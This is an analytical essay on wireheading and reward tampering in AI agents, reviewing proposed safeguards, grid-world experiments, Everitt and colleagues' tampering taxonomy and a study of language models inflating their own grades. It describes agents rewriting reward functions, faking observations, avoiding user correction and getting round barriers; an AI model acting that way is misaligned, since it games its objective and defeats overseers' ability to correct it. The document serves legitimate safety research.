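| Hidden or hardwired reward function | The agent cannot reach the code, as in Lenat's repair of Eurisko | Likely to work on early systems; a superintelligent one could break in, use a third party or influence its designers |
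| Resetting reward function | Any edit expires after a short time | The agent can make one temporary edit after another |
| Utility indifference | Stuart Armstrong's proposal to adjust the reward so that the agent does not care about a particular event, such as a change to its goals | Indirect actions and third parties can get round it |
| Outside controls | Rules and surveillance, or a network of machines that correct one another | Rules are unlikely to work well on machines; a network might |
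| Competition | Machines that wirehead stagnate and lose out to those that don't | A single dominant superintelligence would have no competitors |
| Learned reward function | Dewey's proposal that the agent weigh many possible utility functions against the evidence | The agent may learn to value the wrong target |

Omohundro agrees with much of this. He expects an intelligent machine to treat any barrier to self-modification as a problem to solve. If its designers gave it a revulsion against changing its own code, it might build another agent to do that work instead. Both men therefore doubt that a barrier would stop a capable machine that tried to get past it, but they disagree about whether the machine would try. In Omohundro's example, a robot whose goal is to win games has no reason to break into its register.

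### The 99% argument

Yampolskiy mainly objects that the agent may misjudge what a change will do. In an example he takes from Yudkowsky, Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he knows what the pill does. Yampolskiy replies that an agent that finds a pill in real life does not know what it does, and that no agent can predict the future perfectly. An agent that judges changes to its reward function with 99% accuracy, which he calls a superhuman achievement, will still get one decision in 100 wrong. He says a superintelligent machine will make trillions of decisions per second, so it will go astray "as soon as it is turned on".

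If the errors are independent, the chance of getting 100 such decisions right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, and the chance of getting 1,000 right is about 1 in 23,000. The argument holds up to this point, but almost all of the trillions of decisions, such as which chess move to examine next, have nothing to do with the reward function. An agent that considered one change to its reward function a day would take 69 days to reach an even chance of having made a mistake.

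Many mistakes would also be harmless, because an agent that wrongly rejects a good change misses an improvement but keeps its goals. Suppose one proposed change in ten is harmful and the agent misjudges 1% of those. It then accepts a harmful change once in 1,000 decisions, and its chance of making 100 decisions without accepting one is about 90%.

An unsure agent can also decline. Omohundro expects agents to deliberate carefully before modifying themselves, because a change that subtly altered their goals could spoil their whole future by their present standards. This is a good reply, though it does not make the agent perfectly safe. Imagine a rewrite that would make the agent 5% better at its task for good, but has a probability *p* of ruining it. If the agent maximises expected utility and has no way to investigate further, it accepts whenever

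(1 − p) × 1.05 > 1

which means whenever *p* is below about 4.8%. It would knowingly run a 4% risk of ruin, and after ten such rewrites its chance of being intact would be only 66%. An agent that could first test the rewrite on a copy of itself would do much better.

Yampolskiy is right that the required accuracy is very high, particularly since an agent that acquires the wrong goal by mistake may then defend it. To have a 99% chance of making a million rewrites without a bad one, an agent would need an error rate of about one in 100 million. But his 99% figure is invented, and it gives no reason to expect immediate failure. Most such failures also wouldn't be wireheading, because a bad rewrite could break the agent or give it almost any goal, with no particular tendency towards high reward.

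Yampolskiy also objects that an agent that fully understood its own design might realise that its "meta-goal" is to fulfil goals in general, and switch to an easier one. This assumes that understanding its design would give the agent a reason to change its goal, which Omohundro denies. A robot that wants to win at chess can understand exactly how it came to want that and still have no reason to want something else. If it really wants a high score, it was already prone to wirehead before it understood its design.

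### Simulated agents that planned further ahead

Tomasik (2014) suggests that agents may avoid wireheading either because they are too dumb to know how or because they are smart enough to see that it would work against their present goals. He calls the argument speculative and expects experiments to test it.

Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019), in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, ran an early set of such experiments with a computable approximation of AIXI. The agent moved around a square grid, between 7 and 20 cells wide, looking for a dispenser that gave a high reward. One blue tile let it get reward without finding the dispenser. In one version, stepping on the tile replaced the reward signal with a number near 10¹⁶. In others, it replaced the reward function or made the agent observe reward dispensers wherever it went.

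Agents with limited computing power sometimes failed to wirehead. When the experimenters let the planner look far enough ahead, the agents wireheaded consistently, though the published results don't include success rates. The weak agents' behaviour fits the first half of Tomasik's suggestion, and the strong agents' behaviour doesn't contradict the second half, because they were built to maximise whatever reward they would receive, and stepping on the tile was the best way to do that. They also knew the layout of the grid from the start, apart from the dispenser's position, so they had little to discover.

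Majha and colleagues raise a problem for Hibbard's design that these simulations did not test. A cleaning robot whose reward depends on beliefs stored in its memory could edit that memory so that it believes the room is tidy. The paper leaves open whether an agent that updates its beliefs correctly would have any incentive to do this. The answer seems to depend on how the agent judges the edit. An agent that uses its present model would foresee an untidy room and a deluded robot, whereas one that cares only about what it will believe afterwards would consider the edit ideal.

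### Does training produce an agent that wants reward?

All these arguments assume an agent with a known aim. Alex Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, objects that reinforcement learning need not produce an agent that aims at reward. In the methods he considers, the training algorithm uses reward to strengthen whatever computation led to it. A robot rewarded for cleaning may learn to clean without caring about the reward itself. Training would not have strengthened tampering if the robot never tampered with its reward during training. If it has come to care about clean floors, it may avoid tampering for the same reason as Omohundro's robot.

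Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne (2022) reach a more pessimistic conclusion in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward*. They imagine a box that displays a number showing how well the world is going, and a camera that reads the number and passes it to the agent as reward. From its experience, the agent cannot tell whether its reward follows the number on the box or the number the camera reads. An agent that plans under uncertainty has reason to find out, and can do so by holding a paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. The reward rises, and the agent's best plan becomes to control what the camera reads and prevent anyone from interfering.

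Cohen and his colleagues assume that the agent gives up little by running the experiment, that nothing in its design strongly favours the hypothesis about the box, and that it plans to obtain reward over the long term. Turner disputes the last assumption for trained systems. The two positions are compatible, because Cohen and his colleagues describe what a capable reward-seeker would do, while Turner doubts that training will produce one. Turner rightly warns against inferring a system's aims from its training signal, but this does not show that training never produces a reward-seeker.

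### Language models that grade themselves

A model can also learn to inflate its reward without planning to. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: judging whether a film review was positive, doing single-digit arithmetic and summarising a news article in one sentence. Each run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples. The training method made an output more likely when it earned more than the recent average reward.

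The experiment compared three conditions. In "Control", the reward came from an external score of the answer. In "Honest", the model also graded its own answer from 0 to 1, but the grade did not affect the reward. In "Selfgrade", the grade was the reward. Honest and Selfgrade used the same prompts, so any difference between them should come from whether the grade determined the reward.

Llama's summaries showed the largest effect. In Control, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20. In Selfgrade, reward rose to about 0.95 while accuracy was about 0.05. Africa and Ting define grade inflation as the average self-grade minus the average accuracy. For summarisation, it was about 0.92 in Selfgrade and about 0.55 in Honest, so the models overrated their summaries even when a high grade brought no reward, and rewarding the grade added about 0.37 more. Part of the 0.55 may come from measuring accuracy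 with ROUGE, which counts the words a summary shares with a reference text and can give even a good summary a low score. On the film reviews, inflation in Selfgrade was only about 0.20.

The fall in accuracy is weaker evidence than the rise in grades, because only the grade determined reward in the Selfgrade condition. The models therefore did not abandon a rewarded task for an easier source of reward. The experimenters had also given them that source, as they had given the rats the lever. Mistral still got 75% of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting suggest that capable models may treat the task and the grade as additive sources of reward, but correct answers earned no reward in this condition. A simpler explanation is that Mistral could already do arithmetic and training did not destroy the ability.

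The result fits Turner's account of training quite well. High grades earned high reward, so the algorithm made high grades more common, and neither model had to want reward or understand where it came from. A stricter test would also reward correct answers and require the model to discover how to access its own score.

Ignoring the self-grade removed much of the problem. On arithmetic and film reviews, where the right answer is clear, grade inflation in the Honest condition was near zero or negative. Africa and Ting still doubt that ignoring the self-grade will be enough for more capable models, which might inflate their grades to influence whether people deploy them.

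## Everitt and colleagues' classification of reward tampering, and how the earlier ideas fit it

Yampolskiy used "wireheading" to describe rewriting reward functions, faking observations and manipulating people. Between 2016 and 2021, Tom Everitt, Marcus Hutter and several colleagues sorted these cases by which part of the reward process the agent interferes with. This matters because different kinds of interference need different remedies.

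### From one distortion to two classes

In 2016, Everitt and Hutter still put the whole problem into a single function. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, a chess judge looks at the state of the world *s* and issues an inner reward *ř*, which is 1 if the agent wins and −1 if it loses. The agent receives

r = d_s(ř)

where *d_s* is the "self-delusion function". Normally it leaves the reward unchanged. If the agent has altered its sensors to report a win every time, *d_s* turns every inner reward into 1. The formula shows that the reward changed between the judge and the agent, but not where or how.

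Everitt and Hutter proposed forbidding any action that makes the rewards an agent expects to see differ from those it would expect given its beliefs about what the judge wants. For example, an agent that fixes its reward at 1 is certain to see a 1, but its beliefs about what the judge wants don't justify that certainty. In a toy test with 20 states and rewards from −3 to 3, an ordinary reward-maximiser always chose a state where a delusion made the reward appear to be 3. Under most settings, the restricted agent had only undeluded states to choose from. The theory covers only an agent that acts once and receives one reward, so little can be concluded from it about longer tasks.

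In *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, Everitt and Hutter (2018) classified the distortion by whether an agent with a preprogrammed reward function corrupts the reward signal, the reward function or the observation. To illustrate corruption of the reward signal, they imagine a program that looks after a computer system and notices that one variable in memory matches its reward almost perfectly. It raises the variable far beyond the normal range, then encrypts the system so that nothing can lower it. They call directly increasing the signal in this way "the quintessential wireheading problem" and put the rats in the same category. An agent that writes its own software update corrupts the reward function. A surveillance agent rewarded for low crime corrupts its observations if it blacks out its cameras, and Everitt and Hutter put the delusion box in this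 category too.

Everitt and colleagues distinguish corrupting the reward signal from changing the reward function partly because their effects differ in duration. Corrupting the signal changes the reward at one step, while a changed function can keep raising the reward at later steps. The rats are a good example of signal corruption, since they had to keep pressing the lever to keep the current coming.

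The 2019 first version of Everitt and colleagues' reward tampering paper had separate categories for tampering with the reward function, with the feedback that trains it, and with its inputs. The final version has two categories: reward function tampering, which includes wireheading and feedback tampering, and reward-function input tampering, which includes the delusion box.

### Rocks and diamonds

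Everitt and colleagues illustrate reward function tampering with a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants only diamonds. At each step the agent receives

R = Θ_diamond × (diamonds in goal area) + Θ_rock × (rocks in goal area)

The two Θs are the reward parameters, each either +1 or −1. Both are tiles on the grid, and the agent flips a parameter by stepping on its tile. The user is also a tile. When the agent steps on it, the parameters take their intended values, +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. These values are reversed at the start. Under Everitt and colleagues' conditions for intended behaviour, the agent must not step on the parameter tiles or walk around the user to avoid correction.

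The grid holds one diamond and two rocks, which gives these rewards once the objects are in place:

| What the agent does | Reward it observes per step | Intended reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Visits the user, then gathers the diamond | 1 | 1 |
| Avoids the user and gathers both rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Sets both parameters to +1 and gathers everything | 3 | −1 |

A standard agent chooses the last option. It has an instrumental goal to tamper because it can flip the diamond parameter, and doing so raises its reward.

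Everitt and colleagues draw such situations as causal influence diagrams, in which an arrow runs from each thing to whatever it affects. Here the agent's action affects the reward along two paths. One runs through the position of the rocks and diamonds, which is how the user wants the agent to earn reward. The other runs through the reward parameters. A good remedy removes the path through the parameters and keeps the other.

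Which path counts as tampering depends partly on the designer, who regards certain tiles as the reward function and has said how the agent may affect it. In a puzzle game where flipping those tiles was part of the challenge, the same moves would be good play.

### Judging the future by the present reward function

The remedy for reward function tampering is current-reward-function optimisation, which Everitt and colleagues trace to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. At the present step *k*, a standard agent maximises the sum of R(S_t; Θ_t) over future steps *t*, so it scores each future state by the reward function that will be running then. The redesigned agent uses the function running now for every future state, so it maximises the sum of R(S_t; Θ_k).

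At the start of the rocks-and-diamonds task, the current reward function gives +1 for a rock and −1 for a diamond. Under that function, flipping the diamond parameter and gathering everything is worth 2 − 1 = 1 per step, while gathering only the rocks is worth 2. The agent therefore has no reason to step on the tile that flips the parameter.

The agent may still spend its remaining time removing the rocks it has just delivered if something alters the reward function halfway through. Everitt and colleagues describe two ways of handling this.

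One variant takes the change into account when it plans. It foresees that if it visits the user, it will later gather the diamond, which its present function scores at −1. So it avoids the user, protects its reward function and gathers the rocks, much as Omohundro's argument about goal preservation predicts. This earns an intended reward of −2 per step, worse than the tampering agent's −1. It also breaks the condition about walking around the user. Current-reward-function optimisation removes the agent's incentive to change its reward function in its own favour, but not its incentive to keep a faulty one.

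The other variant ignores the change and plans as if its present reward function will determine all its later actions, so it has no preference between passing the user and avoiding the user. It doesn't dodge the correction or step on the parameter tiles, and it gathers the diamond after the user has corrected it. However, it is also unlikely to protect its reward function from accidents. This variant is better for designers who expect to correct their own mistakes, and it is clearly the better one in this grid.

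Both variants need access to the reward function, so that they can ask how it would score an imagined state. Everitt and colleagues' claims also depend on assumptions about that function:

- It is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other agents could read it, the agent might change it to persuade them that it will cooperate.
- It is state-based, meaning that it scores the state of the world and not the reward function the agent will have later.
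- It carries no information about how the world will change. Otherwise the agent might alter the function just to learn something from the user's reaction. Only the variant that protects its reward function needs this assumption.

Everitt and colleagues admit that many real situations will not fully satisfy these conditions. A company's reward code, for example, is hardly private if competitors or regulators can inspect it.

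The design worked in a small experiment in Everitt, Kumar and Hutter's *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*. They borrowed a mechanic from the puzzle game *Baba Is You*, in which players change the rules by pushing words around. The reward function initially rewarded collecting diamonds, but there were more rocks than diamonds. A standard agent soon learned to push the word "reward" so that it was rewarded for rocks instead. The redesigned agent left the word alone, and it earned less reward but did much better at collecting diamonds. It estimated separately how many rocks and how many diamonds it could collect, and used the estimate for whichever object the current rules rewarded. This is evidence that the idea can work in a learning system, though the experimenters had already identified the reward function for the agent, and the initial function was correct.

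### Learning from the user without manipulating the user

An agent that ignores future changes to its reward function also fails to prepare for them. Everitt and colleagues discuss two designs that let an agent plan for correction but give it no incentive to manipulate the feedback.

A direct learner treats the user's feedback as evidence about an intended reward function that it cannot change. In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, it visits the user as soon as possible to find out what to collect. To do this well, it needs the designer to supply an accurate account of how feedback relates to the user's wishes. It may also seek information in unpleasant ways, such as forcefully interrogating the user.

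In the counterfactual design, the agent optimizes the reward function that would have resulted if it had followed a fixed, harmless policy. In the grid, that policy might be to go to the user and stay there. An agent that has learned how the user makes corrections can predict that the function would then have rewarded diamonds, so it gathers diamonds. Manipulating the real user would not change what would have happened under the harmless policy. However, the agent may ignore a correction that the user makes later for a good reason.

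### Why the agent can still fake what it sees

In another version of the grid, the agent sees only the four tiles above and to the right of it. The reward function counts the diamonds in its latest view of the goal area. Stepping on a special tile adds a fake diamond to the agent's view, which stays there as the agent moves, like a picture taped to a camera lens. The agent gets the most reward by filling its view with fake diamonds and then visiting the goal area.

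Judging the future by the present reward function does not prevent this. The agent imagines a future in which it sees four diamonds, applies its present function to that view and gets a high score. The function never changes. Ring and Orseau made this point in their footnote on the Gödel machine, since using the delusion box requires no rewrite.

The same fix is hard to apply to observations, according to the 2019 version of the paper. The agent would have to judge the future as if its present camera were still working normally. Designers can give the agent access to its reward function, which is usually a program on a nearby computer. But the relationship between the world and a camera picture is far more complicated, and nobody has a program for it to give the agent.

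A reward function based on the whole history of actions and observations could, in principle, stop the faking. It could reward the agent only for going one step up, one step right and then stopping, which is the best way to gather the diamond in this grid. But a designer who already knows the right sequence of moves could program those moves directly.

Everitt and colleagues therefore formalise Hibbard's proposal as a belief-based reward, R(B_t; Θ), where *B_t* is the agent's belief state, a summary of what it has learned from its history. As in Hibbard's design, the agent gets no reward for a picture it knows it taped to its own lens. Observations remain useful because they inform the agent's beliefs about the world.

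The 2021 paper adds an account of what happens when the way an agent represents its beliefs changes. Suppose one predictive model records 90% confidence that the world is in state 1, rather than state 2, as (0.9, 0.1). A later model might list the states in the opposite order and record the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that gives reward for a high first number would then reward the opposite behaviour, although nothing in the world had changed. Yampolskiy's "ontological crisis" is a larger-scale version of this failure. As with the reward function, an agent can either protect its predictive model or plan as if the model will stay the same. In the second case, it has no instrumental goal to influence the model, provided that the reward function is fixed and the model is private.

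The 2019 version also addresses Majha and colleagues' worry that a robot might edit its own memory. None of the paper's agents has an incentive to do so, because they all plan with their present beliefs. A system's planner may still exploit errors in its learned model and choose plans that work only in that model. Everitt and Hutter think this is usually less dangerous, because such plans tend to fail.

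Belief-based rewards solve input tampering only if the reward function reads the agent's beliefs correctly and the agent can observe, at least sometimes, whether it has done the task. The first condition is a serious obstacle for neural networks, whose internal representations are hard to interpret. Everitt and colleagues show that a suitable reward function exists for their grid, but finding one for a household robot would be much harder.

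### Gao's narrower use of "wireheading"

The AI researcher Leo Gao proposes a stricter vocabulary in *Clarifying wireheading terminology*. He reserves "wireheading" for tampering directly with the reward signal that enters the learning algorithm, such as setting the register that holds the reward. He calls changing the reward function "reward function tampering" and feeding it misleading inputs "reward function input tampering". He uses "specification gaming" or "reward hacking" for cases where an agent gets a high score in a way its designers did not intend, but without tampering with the signal, the function or its inputs.

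By contrast, *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey that summarises Everitt and colleagues' scheme, defines wireheading as rewriting the source code of the implemented reward function, which Gao's definition excludes. Taken literally, the survey's definition excludes the rats that gave wireheading its name, since they pressed a lever and didn't rewrite any code. Gao's usage is closer to the original meaning and to the 2018 scheme.

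One reader replied to Gao that all three kinds of tampering should stay under one name, because an agent that evaluates its plans using a model of the world would reject them all. A cleaning robot whose goal is to reduce the amount of rubbish lying around gains nothing by breaking its camera. Another reader rightly objected that this depends on the agent's current values, which might rate seizing the reward very highly. The rocks-and-diamonds examples give a further reason to use separate names, because the remedy for a modifiable reward function does not solve the problem of fake diamonds.

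### Placing the earlier cases

The table below applies both sets of definitions to the cases from 1954 to 2014.

| Case | What the agent changes | Place in the 2021 scheme | Gao's term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rats pressing a lever | The reward signal in the brain | Reward function tampering, by analogy | Wireheading |
| Eurisko's rewritten standards | The rule for valuing results | Reward function tampering | Reward function tampering |
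| Eurisko's parasite rule | The record that the rating formula reads | Input tampering | Input tampering |
| 2011 reinforcement learner | A reward already issued | Reward function tampering, though Everitt and colleagues put the delusion box under input tampering | Wireheading |
| 2011 goal-seeker | The observations that show whether it has succeeded | Input tampering | Input tampering |
| 2011 prediction-seeker | The observations it has to predict | Outside the scheme, though it works like input tampering | Closest to input tampering |
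| 2011 knowledge-seeker | Nothing, since it declines to keep using the box | Outside the scheme | None |
| Yampolskiy: simulating the reward button | The reward signal | Reward function tampering | Wireheading |
| Yampolskiy: rewriting the reward function | The reward function | Reward function tampering | Reward function tampering |
| Yampolskiy: manipulating people | The feedback they give | Reward function tampering, as feedback tampering | No separate term |
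| Yampolskiy: "perverse instantiation" | Nothing in the reward process | Not tampering | Specification gaming |

The classification of the 2011 reinforcement learner is the most debatable. Everitt and colleagues imagine an AI that builds a delusion box "around itself and its implemented RF" (reward function). The function is inside the box, so it receives false information. But in Ring and Orseau's model, the reward comes from the inner environment as part of the observation, so it is calculated before the box runs. The box then replaces the result with a 1, which is tampering with the reward function's output.

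It is better to reserve "reward function" for the rule that turns information about the world into a reward. One could defend Everitt and colleagues by applying the term to the agent's utility function, which just reads the latest reward from the observation, since the box does falsify what that function reads. But by that reasoning, the overwritten variable in the 2018 example and the current in the rat's brain would also be false inputs, leaving hardly any distinction between output and input.

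The classification affects which remedy would work. If the 2011 reinforcement learner could query its reward function and apply it to future observations, it would gain nothing by overwriting the reward. It would then have an incentive to fake the rest of the observation, as the goal-seeker does. Doing so would deprive it of information it might need, which Everitt and colleagues note weakens the incentive when the agent and the reward function share a camera. If the reward function has its own camera, the agent can feed it false input and still receive accurate observations itself.

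The prediction-seeker fakes its observations in the same way as the goal-seeker, but it has no task reward. Its score depends only on whether its guess matches what it sees next. Everitt and colleagues leave such "intrinsic objectives" to future work. They define input tampering by how observations relate to the features of the world that matter for the task, so the definition does not cover the prediction-seeker or the knowledge-seeker.

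The rats fit only by analogy, because the definition of tampering depends on what a designer intended, and a rat has no such designer. The label makes sense if food and other normal rewards stand in for the intended ones, since the electric current bypasses them. But if the experimenters count as the designers, the rats weren't tampering, because the box was built for lever pressing. Eurisko fits better because Lenat intended it to value useful discoveries.

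In "perverse instantiation", a machine satisfies the literal wording of a goal in a way its designer did not want. Everitt and Hutter give a similar example in the 2019 version of the paper. A lift rewarded for keeping total waiting time low may pick people up quickly and never let them out. Nothing has interfered with the reward function, which leaves out the time people spend inside. Current-reward-function optimisation would not help, because the lift's present function already favours keeping them there.
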